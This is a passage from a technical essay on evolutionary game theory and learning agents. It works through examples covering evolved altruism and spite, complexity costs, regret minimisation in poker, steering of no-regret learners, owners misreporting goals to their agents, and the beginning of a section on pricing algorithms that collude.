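Take m = 1 and k = 0.5. Two selfish players each choose 2/3 and earn 0.444. Two players with α = 1/3 each choose 0.75 and earn 0.469. Two complete altruists, with α = 1, choose 1 and earn 0.5, which is the most that two players making the same choice can get. (These figures, and the others worked out below for particular values of k, are calculations for this text.)

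### How an altruist spreads among selfish players

Two altruists do better than two selfish players, but whether altruism can evolve depends on how a lone altruist does in a selfish population. The table gives the payoff to the row player when k = 0.5, assuming each player knows the other's α.

| | Selfish partner | Partner with α = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Selfish** | 0.4444 | 0.4649 |
| **α = 1/3** | 0.4463 | 0.4688 |

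The altruist earns more than a selfish player would, whichever kind of partner it meets. Against a selfish player, it chooses 0.727 instead of 0.667. The extra effort makes the partner's own effort more productive, so the partner raises its choice from 0.667 to 0.682 out of self-interest. The altruist gains more from this increase than it loses through its own extra effort. The partner gains even more than the altruist, but altruists are rare at first, so most selfish players meet each other and earn only 0.4444.

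Altruism stops paying beyond a certain point. In a population of complete altruists, a newcomer with α = 1/3 puts in less effort than the others and earns 0.52 while they earn 0.5 among themselves. The only evolutionarily stable value is

α = k/(2 − k)

To see why, suppose that a player wants the highest fitness and foresees the partner's reaction. If the partner's parameter is α, each extra unit of the player's effort changes the partner's effort by k(1 + α)/2, and each unit of that change alters the player's fitness by k·aᵢ. A player who doesn't foresee the reaction but cares about the partner adds αk·aⱼ to the value of each extra unit of effort. When both players choose the same effort, the two additions are equal if α = k(1 + α)/2, which rearranges to the formula. A player with this α acts as though it had taken the partner's reaction into account, although it only best-responds.

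With k = 0.5 the stable value is 1/3, and with k = −0.5 it is −1/5. Spite works through the same mechanism. A spiteful player fishes more than would be best for it if its partner's effort were fixed, but a selfish partner responds by fishing less, so the spiteful player earns 0.161 instead of 0.160. But once everyone is spiteful, everyone earns only 0.156. Possajennikov found in *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences* that spite is stable for a large set of parameters in games with quadratic payoffs like these.

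So the utility function that evolves need not equal fitness, even when selection works perfectly. An analyst who assumed that these players maximise their own payoff would predict a choice of 0.667 when k = 0.5, but would observe 0.75. The analyst could fix the model without mentioning altruism, because a player with α = 1/3 makes the same choices, for every k, as a selfish player who believes that k is a third larger than it is. As in the medical AI example, the analyst can't separate beliefs from goals using these choices alone, but could do so by offering the player a chance to give up some of its own payoff to benefit its partner.

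Fitness and utility can also diverge without any partners. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), which studies selection among AI agents that are repeatedly copied, cites earlier results that selection need not favour maximisers of expected fitness when everyone faces the same risk. For example, suppose each member of one type has 3 offspring in wet years and 0.2 in dry years, while each member of another always has 1.1. The first type averages more offspring (1.6 if the years are equally likely), but over one wet and one dry year it shrinks to 60% of its original size while the second grows by 21%.

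### The same players after the game changes

Now let k change from 0.5 to −0.5 after the players' rules and preferences have evolved. The players observe the change, but selection has had no time to act on it. Each player in the table meets others of its own kind.

| | Choice at k = 0.5 | Payoff | Choice at k = −0.5 | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rule "choose 2/3"** | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.667 | 0 |
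| **Selfish maximiser** | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.400 | 0.160 |
| **Maximiser with α = 1/3** | 0.750 | 0.469 | 0.375 | 0.164 |

Before the change, the rule-follower and the selfish maximiser can't be told apart by how they play, but afterwards the rule-follower earns nothing. The fixed-utility model correctly predicts the behaviour of both maximisers if the analyst has the right α, but not that of the rule-follower.

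The maximisers with α = 1/3 do best in the new game, but selection lowers α. A selfish newcomer among them earns 0.167, so selfishness spreads, followed by spite, until α reaches −1/5. A fixed utility function therefore describes these players well over one lifetime but poorly over many generations.

### Letting fixed rules compete with maximisers

In the models of Bester and Güth and of Possajennikov, everyone maximises some utility function, so the models can show which function evolves but not whether evolution would produce maximisers at all. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, by DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, removes this restriction by letting two kinds of strategy compete. A "behavioural" strategy always plays the same action, whoever the partner is. A "rational" strategy has some α and best-responds to what it knows about the partner. Each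 player knows the other's strategy before choosing.

Fixed actions matter because maximisers can be manipulated. The spiteful player gains only because its selfish partner changes its action in response. Against a partner who always chooses 0.4, the spiteful player earns 0.1596, slightly less than the 0.16 it could have earned without spite.

Their first result, Proposition 1, covers symmetric two-player games that satisfy three technical conditions, one of which is that any pair of α values leads to exactly one equilibrium. (The Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section fails this condition. Two players with α = 0.5 would each defect against a cooperator and cooperate with a defector, so there are two equilibria, and in each of them one player exploits the other.) In games that qualify, no evolutionarily stable strategy remains. Two sorts of population are still "neutrally stable", which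 means that a rare newcomer can do as well as the incumbents but not better:

- players who always choose the equilibrium action of selfish players, which is 2/3 when k = 0.5
- maximisers whose α is stable against other maximisers, which is 1/3 when k = 0.5

Imitators can enter either population because they earn the same payoff as its existing members. A selfish maximiser who joins the first population also plays 2/3 and earns 0.444. If such maximisers become common by chance, altruists can spread, because they now meet partners who respond to their effort. In a population of altruists, a newcomer that always plays 0.75 earns 0.469, like everyone else. If these imitators grow to half the population, a less generous rule, "always play 0.7", earns 0.4696 on average, more than the 0.4688 the others earn. Play can then move back towards 2/3.

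DiGiovanni and colleagues then subtract a penalty, ε_R, from a maximiser's payoff because, unlike a fixed rule, it has to work out a best response to each partner. They state in Proposition 2 that, for any positive ε_R, the only equilibrium is the fixed rule that plays the selfish equilibrium action, and that this rule is evolutionarily stable.

The reason is that a fixed rule can now copy the altruistic maximisers' action without the deduction for maximising. Suppose maximising lowers a player's payoff by 0.001. Altruistic maximisers then earn 0.4678, and a newcomer that always plays 0.75 earns 0.4688 against them. Once the fixed rule has taken over, nobody responds to others' effort, so generosity is no longer reciprocated. A rule of 0.6875 does better against 0.75, a slightly lower rule does better against that, and the process ends at 2/3. At that point a selfish maximiser would also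 play 2/3, but would earn 0.001 less than everyone else because of the deduction. Each player now earns about 0.023 less than the altruistic maximisers did after the deduction.

So when agents always play the same game, evolution in the model favours a rule of thumb over a utility maximiser, even if the penalty for maximising is tiny.

### Several games and a cost for each rule

The calculation changes when players face several games, because a player who relies on fixed actions needs one for each game. DiGiovanni and colleagues represent this with a second penalty, ε_P, for every parameter in a strategy. A rule-follower incurs ε_P for each different action on its list. A maximiser uses one α in all the games, so its total penalty is ε_R + ε_P. With many dissimilar games, the rule-follower's total penalty becomes large.

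DiGiovanni and colleagues have no theorem for this case and rely on simulations of two externality games that differ only in k. Each population had ten players, who started with random strategies and played for 30 rounds. In each round, a player usually switched to the best response to one randomly chosen member of the population, taking costs into account. Occasionally it switched to a random strategy, with a probability that started at 1% and fell to zero before the end. As they note, this resembles learning within a lifetime more than genetic inheritance. They set m = 1 and ε_R = 0.00001, and tuned ε_P to roughly the smallest value at which the population almost always ended up as maximisers.

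In one experiment, players spent half their time in a game with almost no interaction (k = 0.001) and half in a game whose k varied from −0.9 to 0.9 across runs. With ε_P = 0.001, the evolved α had the same sign as the second game's k, and its magnitude grew with the magnitude of k. When that k was between −0.1 and 0.1, α was about zero. When the second game's k was −0.01, the two games were so similar that a single fixed action worked in both, and no tested value of ε_P produced maximisers.

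Another experiment varied how often each game was played. An even mixture of k = 0.5 and k = −0.5 produced mild altruism, although the average of k = 0 might suggest selfishness. In a mixture of k = −0.75 and k = 0.05, the population became spiteful even when only about a tenth of games had k = −0.75, and raising that share barely changed the result. When one of the games almost never occurred, players reverted to a single fixed action.

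The last experiment mixed two games, one with k = 0.5 and the other with k = −0.5, and raised ε_P, the penalty per parameter, from zero. With no penalty, most populations played the selfish equilibrium in each game. At intermediate penalties, they oscillated between selfish maximisers and fixed rules that exploited them. A penalty of 0.0015 was enough to produce maximisers with a nonzero α in every mixture of the two games. Total payoffs were then at their highest if at least half of the games had the positive externality, but close to their lowest if 90% had the negative one, because the maximisers that evolved there were spiteful.

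### How much the second parameter must cost

The cost per parameter in these simulations was 100 to 200 times the cost of maximising. DiGiovanni and colleagues concede that this "might appear unrealistically large". They argue that an animal or a program incurs the cost of developing a general decision procedure only once, but incurs a cost for every special rule it learns, and again whenever it has to recognise which rule applies.

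The ratio looks less worrying once its origin is clear. In the even mixture of k = 0.5 and k = −0.5, the stable α is about 0.15, and players with this α earn 0.3090 on average. This α is a compromise between 1/3, which would suit the first game, and −1/5, which would suit the second. A rule-follower among these players can earn slightly more, 0.3104, by always playing 0.73 in the first game and 0.44 in the second. It therefore spreads unless the payoff penalty for its second parameter exceeds the penalty for maximising by at least 0.0014, which is close to the 0.0015 that sufficed in the simulations.

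So the difference between the two costs matters here, rather than their ratio. Suppose maximising costs 0.01, a thousand times the simulated value, and each parameter costs 0.012. No fixed rule could invade these maximisers, because a list of two actions would cost too much and a single action for both games would earn too little. The required difference is less than half a percent of what the players earn.

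That only shows that the threshold is low for this pair of games. Since DiGiovanni and colleagues tuned ε_P until maximisers appeared, their results don't indicate whether real animals or programs face such a cost. They say an ideal cost function would need an accurate model of the energy that different kinds of thinking require, which they don't attempt to build.

Adding more games to the model's two should help maximisers if rule-followers must list an action for each game, because the list gets longer while a maximiser still needs only a single α. But the model doesn't let players use a formula such as "choose 0.533 + 0.267k". This rule of thumb has two parameters, reproduces the selfish choices at k = 0.5 and k = −0.5, and gives an answer for every other k. At k = 0 it earns 0.2489, when the best possible is 0.25. If such formulas were available, a hundred externality games would favour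 maximisers little more than two games do. Maximisers would have a clearer advantage across games with different structures, where no short formula fits, but a single α might not work well across those games either.

### Partners who cannot see each other's preferences

All of these results assume that players know each other's utility functions. Altruism benefits the altruist in the externality game only because the partner expects the altruist to make a high choice and reacts to that expectation.

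If preferences are hidden instead, a rare newcomer doesn't change what others do. In a selfish population, everyone plays 2/3. An altruist with α = 1/3 responds with 0.722 and earns 0.4414, less than the 0.4444 of the selfish players. In a population of altruists who all play 0.75, a selfish newcomer plays 0.6875 and earns 0.4727, more than the altruists' 0.4688. Possajennikov likewise concluded that only selfish preferences are stable in quadratic games under incomplete information. *Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) shows more generally that if nobody can observe preferences, any stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the underlying game.

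Recent work often still assumes that players know each other's utility functions. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) derives cooperation from evolving altruism in two-player, two-strategy games, and acknowledges that its players have perfect information about each other's altruism. DiGiovanni and colleagues defend the assumption by citing proofs that players who meet repeatedly and update their beliefs correctly will, under certain conditions, learn each other's utility functions. They also admit that players often have reasons to send misleading signals. A player who looks altruistic but acts selfishly benefits from its partner's extra effort without making any extra effort itself.

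Heller and Mohlin built a model in which the ability to deceive evolves too. Players can acquire higher levels of cognitive sophistication at a cost, and a player at a higher level sometimes deceives a partner at a lower one about its preferences and plans. For a broad class of games, they prove that an efficient outcome (one with the highest total payoff) is stable if and only if the gain from deviating is smaller than the "effective cost of deception". This is the smallest ratio, across the higher levels, of a level's extra cost to its chance of deceiving a partner at the lowest level. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, a player gains 2 by defecting on a cooperator. If the only available step up costs 0.5 and deceives 20% of the time, the effective cost is 2.5 and cooperation can last, but a success rate of 40% lowers the effective cost to 1.25, which is less than the gain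 from defecting, so cooperation can't last.

A player may find it easier to show others a constraint than a preference. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) models people who play a Prisoner's Dilemma through AI agents. Some people are selfish, and others will cooperate if they expect cooperation. Nobody can see a partner's preferences, but everyone can see which AI the partner has chosen, and one of the two available AIs cannot defect. Choosing that AI makes a promise to cooperate credible, so cooperation can begin even when there are too few cooperative people for it to begin otherwise. Selfish people then earn more by exploiting those who chose the constrained AI, and the share of cooperative people falls until nobody wants that AI.

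This is the opposite of what happens to altruists in the externality game, because selfish partners respond differently. A selfish player in the externality game works harder when its partner does, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma it defects whatever its partner does, so the commitment influences only cooperative partners. Ao and Wu find that the pressure against cooperators can disappear if users may refuse to deal with anyone whose AI is unconstrained, although it continues in some other equilibria.

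### The secret handshake

The stable value k/(2 − k) faces a different problem when players can observe preferences. Dekel and colleagues prove that if evolution can also produce any utility function, a stable outcome must be efficient. Players with α = 1/3 earn 0.469 when they could earn 0.5, so by this argument they shouldn't last, and neither should players who always choose 2/3.

The proof uses the secret handshake, an idea from Robson's *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990). Suppose everyone plays 2/3. A mutant appears that carries a recognisable signal and looks for the same signal in others. It plays 2/3 against incumbents, so it earns what they do, and plays 1 against other mutants, which earns 0.5. It never does worse than the incumbents and sometimes does better, so it spreads. In the version with preferences, the mutant is indifferent between all outcomes, and this unusual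 utility function serves as its signal. Any action is a best response for it, so it can play differently against incumbents and other mutants.

DiGiovanni and colleagues answer that a player who behaves differently towards different partners needs a more complicated strategy than a maximiser or a fixed rule does. If this complexity lowers its payoff by ε_H, a rare mutant of this kind among players of 2/3 earns 0.4444 − ε_H and dies out. In a single game, the fixed rule is then evolutionarily stable again, although it is inefficient. They conjecture that a large enough ε_H would also protect maximisers across several games, but do not prove or simulate this.

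The reply works against very rare mutants, which is all that the definition of an evolutionarily stable strategy requires, but it is much weaker against a small group. When two mutants meet, each gains 0.056 over the ordinary payoff. If ε_H is 0.001, mutants do better than the rest of the population once they make up about 2% of it. A village or a batch of copied programs could easily exceed that share, so a tiny complexity cost protects an inefficient population only if such strategies arrive one at a time.

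### Agents trained together

DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that the model might help predict the behaviour of artificial agents. They rely on the parallel between reinforcement learning and natural selection, and add that developers commonly penalise complex policies during training. Some researchers also argue that neural networks favour simple functions even without a penalty. Agents trained together may therefore come to care about each other's payoffs, "as far as the assumptions of our model are satisfied" by their training tasks. DiGiovanni and colleagues didn't train any agents to test this.

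Two of those assumptions look doubtful for neural networks. A penalty on a network's parameters needn't rise by a fixed amount for every game it learns, since a large network can store many special rules in its existing parameters. Agents in training also usually observe their partners' actions but not their preferences. An agent can infer something about those preferences from repeated play, but if a partner is still learning, its preferences may change before the inference is complete.

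If the assumptions do hold, the training reward is a poor guide to the utility function that training produces. Every player in the simulations gained fitness only from its own payoff, but the survivors were altruists, spiteful players, selfish maximisers or followers of a fixed rule, depending on the mixture of games. An analyst who knew the reward but not the training games couldn't have predicted which would survive.

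## Poker programs that reach near-optimal play by a simple learning rule

The fixed-utility model works best for programs that play two-player poker. The programmer specifies that such a program should maximise the number of chips it wins, so nobody has to infer its objective. The rules of the game also stay the same, and for one version of poker researchers have measured how close a program comes to optimal play. Yet these programs learn by a short rule that includes no model of the opponent and no planning ahead.

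### Regret matching in rock-paper-scissors

Regret is how much more a player would have earned by a different choice, given what the others did. Under a rule called regret matching, a player adds up its regret for each action over all past rounds, then chooses actions with probabilities proportional to the positive totals:

p(k) = R⁺(k) / Σⱼ R⁺(j)

Here R⁺(k) is the total regret for not having played action k, or 0 if that total is negative. If no total is positive, the player picks an action at random.

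Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, work through two rounds of rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. In the first round, the learner plays rock and loses to paper. Paper would have earned 0 instead of −1 and scissors would have earned 1, so the regrets for rock, paper and scissors are 0, 1 and 2. The learner chooses its next move in proportion to these regrets, playing paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. In the second round, it plays scissors and loses to rock. This adds regrets of 1, 2 and 0, bringing the totals to 1, 3 and 2 and the next probabilities to 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3.

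These probabilities fluctuate from round to round, so programmers use the average of all the strategies the learner has played. If the opponent sticks to playing rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each, the average approaches the best response, which is to always play paper and earns 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 a round. The learner gets there by keeping only three running totals.

### What the rule guarantees

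*A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2000) showed that the average regret of a player who follows this rule shrinks to zero, whatever the other players do. Rules with this property are called no-regret rules. The paper's main theorem concerns a more detailed version, which tracks a separate regret for each pair of actions j and k, defined as how much more the player would have earned by playing k every time it played j. If all players use this version, the observed frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of correlated equilibria.

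In a correlated equilibrium, each player follows a signal about what to do, and no player can gain by ignoring it while the others follow it. In Neller and Lanctot's example, Monica and Gary choose between a film and a football match. Going to the film together is worth 2 to her and 1 to him, going to the match together is worth 1 to her and 2 to him, and going to different places is worth nothing to either. If a coin toss decides where they both go, each gets 1.5 on average and neither can gain by going elsewhere. In repeated play, the history that all players have seen can replace the coin as the signal.

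Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, but the reverse is not true, and Hart and Mas-Colell say that their procedure does not guarantee a Nash equilibrium. In two-player zero-sum games, however, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the average strategies of two no-regret players do approach a Nash equilibrium, as Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) note in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*.

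To prove this, suppose player 1 has earned an average of v per round and each player's average regret is at most ε. Then no strategy could earn player 1 more than v + ε against player 2's average strategy. Likewise, no strategy could earn player 2 more than −v + ε against player 1's average strategy, so player 1's average strategy earns at least v − ε against any opponent. If both play their average strategies, player 1 earns at least v − ε and could earn at most v + ε by deviating, a gain of at most 2ε. The same holds for player 2.

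### From one decision to a whole hand of poker

A poker hand involves several decisions and hidden cards. A learner could in principle keep a regret total for every complete plan of play, but even Leduc hold'em, a toy game with six cards and two betting rounds, has more than 10⁸⁶ such plans.

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), introduced in 2007, instead keeps a total for each action in each information set, which is a group of situations that the player can't tell apart because they differ only in hidden information. Leduc hold'em has just 288 information sets.

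Kuhn poker, which uses only a jack, a queen and a king, shows how this works. Each player puts in one chip and receives one card. Suppose player 1 bets another chip and player 2, who holds the queen, must call or fold. Folding loses 1 chip. Calling wins 2 if player 1 has the jack and loses 2 if player 1 has the king. Suppose also that player 1 always bets with the king and bluffs with the jack with probability b. CFR weights each possibility by the probability that the deal and the opponent's actions lead to it. Each of the two deals has a probability of 1/6, so if player 2 folds, its regret for not calling is

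(−2 + 2b)/6 − (−1 − b)/6 = (3b − 1)/6

Player 2 gains more by calling than by folding if player 1 bluffs more than a third of the time. Player 2's regret for not calling then builds up and it calls more often. This makes bluffing less profitable, so player 1's regrets lower its bluffing rate, b. If player 1 never bluffs, player 2 learns to fold, and bluffing becomes profitable. The program learns to bluff at a sensible rate without representing deception.

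The regret is called counterfactual because the weights leave out the player's own earlier choices, as if the player had deliberately played to reach this decision. According to *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018), the sum of these regrets over all information sets is an upper bound on the player's total regret. Reducing each one separately is therefore enough to approach a Nash equilibrium in any finite two-player zero-sum game. The error bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of iterations, so halving it takes four times as many iterations.

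### Measuring the distance from perfect play

Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015), in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, applied CFR+, a faster variant of counterfactual regret minimization, to the smallest version of poker that people play competitively. The game has two players, fixed bet sizes and 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points. CFR+ resets negative regret totals to zero, so the program can return to an action that has done badly as soon as it becomes useful. The computation ran for 1,579 iterations over 68.5 days on a cluster of 200 computers.

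The researchers measured the strategy's quality by its exploitability, which is how much a best-responding opponent can gain on average beyond the value of the game. The value of rock-paper-scissors is 0. A player who chooses rock 40% of the time and the other two 30% each has an exploitability of 0.1, because an opponent can always play paper. The poker strategy's exploitability was 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand (the big blind is a forced bet that sets the stakes), or about one cent per hand with a big blind of $10.

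Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially weakly solved" because the error is too small for anyone to detect by playing. They imagine an opponent who plays the perfect counter-strategy for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. This opponent would still have about a 1-in-20 chance of ending up behind through bad luck with the cards.

Exploitability is much stronger evidence than a good fit to past hands because it covers every possible opponent, including one who has studied the program for years. It therefore limits how much the program can lose through endogenous shift. Some Go programs have beaten champions and then lost to weak opponents, so winning matches does not establish such a limit.

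A strategy with low exploitability may not be a best response to the opponent it faces. Against someone who always plays rock, the equilibrium strategy in rock-paper-scissors earns 0 per round on average, while always playing paper earns 1. The poker program similarly fails to take full advantage of a weak player's mistakes. An analyst could keep the fixed-utility model by saying that the program always believes it faces a perfect opponent, but that belief would never change, however many foolish bets the opponent made.

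The stored strategy is also computed for one set of payoffs. If the program's owner started to care twice as much about losses as about wins, the program would play the same way until someone reran the computation with the new payoffs.

### Why the guarantee stops at two players

Two later programs played no-limit poker, in which players choose the size of their bets. In 2017, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's Libratus beat four leading professionals in two-player games, winning an average of 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 120,000 hands. In 2019, their Pluribus played at tables with five professionals and won an average of 48 thousandths per hand over 10,000 hands, with a standard error of 25 thousandths. Both programs computed a basic strategy by playing against themselves with a form of CFR, then refined it by searching ahead during play.

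The evidence that Pluribus plays well has to come more from its match record. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013), which applies CFR to multiplayer poker, states the theorem linking low regret to Nash equilibrium for two players only. The proof above used player 2's best possible result to set a lower bound on player 1's, which fails with more players because player 1's loss no longer has to equal player 2's gain.

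Monica and Gary illustrate the problem. When a coin decides where they both go, neither has any regret, since always choosing the film would have earned Monica 1 instead of 1.5. Each chooses the film half the time. If they chose independently at that rate, they would meet only half the time and get 0.75 each. Monica could get 1 by always choosing the film, so their average strategies are not a Nash equilibrium. Adding a third person who makes no choices and loses whatever the other two gain makes the game zero-sum, but leaves Monica and Gary's choices and payoffs the same. So with three players, average strategies need not be a Nash equilibrium even when the game is zero-sum and nobody has any regret.

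Even an exact equilibrium would protect Pluribus less than it protects a two-player program. An equilibrium doesn't prevent one player's deviation from harming a third player, or two players from deviating together at the others' expense.

### Opponents who know the learning rule

The poker programs finish most of their learning before they play an opponent. A program that keeps learning during play is predictable to anyone who knows its learning rule. After the first round in the rock-paper-scissors example above, the learner plays paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. An opponent who does the same calculation will play rock and earn 1/3 on average. Neller and Lanctot point out that the opponent can exploit each new bias before the learner corrects it.

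If a learner has no regret in the long run, its opponent's average advantage in a two-player zero-sum game must shrink towards zero, but that advantage can be substantial in a game of limited length. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) studies an "optimiser" that knows the learner's utility function and learning rule. The learner uses multiplicative weights, another common no-regret rule, which gives each action a weight of exp(η × what it would have earned so far).

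Suppose the learner wins 1 if two coins match, the optimiser wins 1 if they differ, and the optimiser alternates between heads and tails. After each heads, the learner is more likely to play heads, but the optimiser switches to tails. The optimiser therefore gains tanh(η) every second round, or about 0.05 a round if η = 0.1, in a game whose value is 0. A maximiser that detected the pattern would win every round, but the learner never detects it because its totals return to zero after every pair of rounds. Programmers usually choose a smaller η for longer games, and η = 0.01 reduces the gain to 0.005 a round.

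Outside zero-sum games, the optimiser can gain much more. The usual benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the payoff a player gets by committing to the best strategy in advance when the other player best-responds. Deng and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, an optimiser can get arbitrarily close to this value per round against any no-regret learner. In some games it can exceed it. The following table shows their example with one payoff set to 0.01. The first number in each cell is the optimiser's payoff and the second is the learner's.

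| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimiser benefits when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. But if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the optimiser loses 2. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, its average payoff can't exceed 0. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

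Suppose they play 1,000 rounds and the learner always picks the action that would have earned the most so far. The optimiser plays Top for 500 rounds, and the learner settles on Left. At that point, Left would have earned 5 in total, Right 0 and Middle −500. The optimiser then plays Bottom for the remaining 500 rounds. Left falls behind Right after about five rounds, but Middle takes all 500 of those rounds to get back to 0, so the learner plays Right almost until the end. The optimiser earns about 990 in total, or nearly 1 a round.

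The learner earns about 0 in total, and no single action would have earned more over the whole game, so it has no regret. But in the rounds when it played Right, Middle would have earned it about 495 more. A player who best-responded to the optimiser's current play would have switched to Middle soon after the change. An analyst who knows the learner's utility function and treats the learner as a best-responder will therefore mispredict its actions for almost half of the game.

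The more detailed version of regret would capture this mistake, because it compares the learner's actual payoff with what it would have earned by playing Middle every time it played Right. Deng and colleagues prove that, against a learner with no regret of this kind, an optimiser can't earn more than the Stackelberg value per round in the long run. The same limit applies to any no-regret learner if the game is constant-sum or the learner has only two actions.

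Steering also requires knowledge and computation that a real opponent may lack. Assos and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can find near-optimal play against a learner like the one above in every general-sum game, though their proof covers only short games. An opponent who doesn't know the best commitment may have to discover it by playing. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) gives a game in which this takes a number of rounds exponential in the number of actions against learners that follow past totals, but far fewer against learners with the stronger guarantee. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) shows by counterexample that an opponent facing two learners may not get even the Stackelberg value. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) measures a steering algorithm by how far its payoff falls short of that value.

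### Owners who misreport their own goals

A learner's own user can also steer the outcome. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2022) consider people who each enter their goals into a no-regret program, which then plays a repeated game on their behalf. Advertisers do this when they bid for space through automated tools. A user can sometimes gain by entering false goals, even though the program does its best with whatever goals it receives. This is because the program takes the others' behaviour as fixed, while its user can foresee how the other programs will react to it.

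In one of their examples, two firms sell the same product. Each chooses a quantity, the price is 1 minus the total quantity, and each unit costs 1/2 to make. If both owners report this cost honestly, their programs each learn to produce 1/6 and each firm earns 1/36. If one owner reports a cost of 3/8 instead, its program produces more, the other firm's program responds by producing less, and the owner's true profit rises to 1/32. This is the externality game from the previous section with m = 1/2 and k = −1, and understating the cost has much the same effect as spite had there. When each owner chooses the most profitable report given the other's, both report 2/5. The table shows their true profits when both report honestly and when both report 2/5, calculated from the same formulas.

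| | Other owner reports 1/2 | Other owner reports 2/5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner reports 1/2** | 0.0278, 0.0278 | 0.0178, 0.0311 |
| **Owner reports 2/5** | 0.0311, 0.0178 | 0.0200, 0.0200 |

The owners are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which understating the cost is the equivalent of defecting.

In another example, one owner has a dominant action, meaning one that is best whatever the other owner does, yet it raises its earnings from 2 to 3 by misreporting a single payoff. If both owners misreport, both can end up better off than with honest reports. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that an owner with a dominant action always has a reason to misreport if committing to a strategy in advance would change the outcome and the program accepts a wide enough range of reports.

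A utility function can therefore fit a program perfectly and still be wrong about the program's owner. An analyst who watched the two firms' programs would infer a production cost of 2/5. If one firm then left the market, the analyst would expect the remaining firm to produce 0.3, the best quantity for a monopolist with that cost. But without a rival, its owner has no reason to lie. The owner would report the true cost of 1/2, and the program would produce 0.25.

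### Treating the owner as the player

These examples suggest treating the owner as the player and the program as the strategy the owner has chosen. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025) formalize this as an "agent design game" in *Position: Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*. There are n stakeholders, and each stakeholder i picks an agent aᵢ from a set Aᵢ, which might include different language models, prompts and tools. The chosen agents then interact, and uᵢ(a₁, …, aₙ) is the average result for stakeholder i, minus what its agent costs. The analyst looks for a Nash equilibrium in the stakeholders' choices of agent.

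In an invented example, two stakeholders negotiate a contract through AI agents. Each can use an expensive model or a cheap one, and the second stakeholder can also add a tool that looks up market prices. In equilibrium, both choose cheap models, the second stakeholder adds the tool, and each receives a payoff of 3.90. If both had used expensive models without the tool, their payoffs would have been 3.91 and 4.23. Banning the tool changes the equilibrium payoffs to 4.62 and 3.85, which raises the total from 7.80 to 8.47 but leaves the second stakeholder slightly worse off.

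The model assumes nothing about how an agent works internally. An agent that always takes the same action can appear in the table beside one that calculates best responses, because only the results of their interaction matter. In a related method, empirical game-theoretic analysis, researchers fill in such a table by running each combination of programs many times, then look for the equilibria of the resulting game.

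The table can only predict choices among the programs in it. With ten candidate programs for each of two owners, an analyst has to test 100 combinations, and a competitor may still deploy a program that isn't in the table. The analyst may also need to measure the payoffs again when the environment changes. The model still assumes a fixed utility function, but it assigns that function to the owner instead of the program. This assumption is easier to defend for a firm that wants profit than for a neural network, although firms also follow rules of thumb.

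How well the owner-as-player model works also depends on how often owners revise their choice. An owner who checks results daily can replace a program soon after a rival starts to exploit it. If the owner checks once a year, the program follows a fixed rule until then, and a rival who knows the rule can steer it the way the optimiser steered the learner from Left to Right.

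## Pricing algorithms that learn high prices together

An equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent in two-player poker, but not in price competition, where the price a firm should charge depends on how its rivals will react. Two firms that repeatedly set prices are in a kind of repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and they can keep prices high by punishing whoever undercuts. Economists call this collusion, or tacit collusion when the firms never communicate about it. Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements, so regulators worry that pricing programs might learn tacit collusion on their own.

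### How a Q-learning program sets prices

Most of the research uses Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table with one entry for each combination of a state and an action. In a pricing game, the state s is usually the set of prices that the firms charged in the last period, and the action a is the firm's next price. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total profit that will follow from charging a in state s, with later profits discounted. After each period, the program updates only the entry it has just used:

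Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [π + δ · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)]

Here π is the profit earned in that period, s′ is the new state, and δ is the discount factor (written γ in the first section). The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves towards the new estimate. Suppose α = 0.15, δ = 0.95, the old entry is 6, the profit is 0.32 and the highest entry for the new state is 6.4. The new entry is then 0.85 × 6 + 0.15 × (0.32 + 0.95 × 6.4) = 6.06.

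In each period, the program either charges the price with the highest entry in the current state or picks a price at random to learn about other prices. The probability of a random pick in period t is exp(−βt), which starts at 1 and gradually falls toward zero. With β = 0.000004, the probability is 67% after 100,000 periods and 2% after a million.

Under certain conditions, a Q-learning program learning alone in a fixed environment is guaranteed to eventually find the optimal policy. This guarantee doesn't hold when two programs learn at once, because each changes the other's environment as it learns.

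### High prices between training partners

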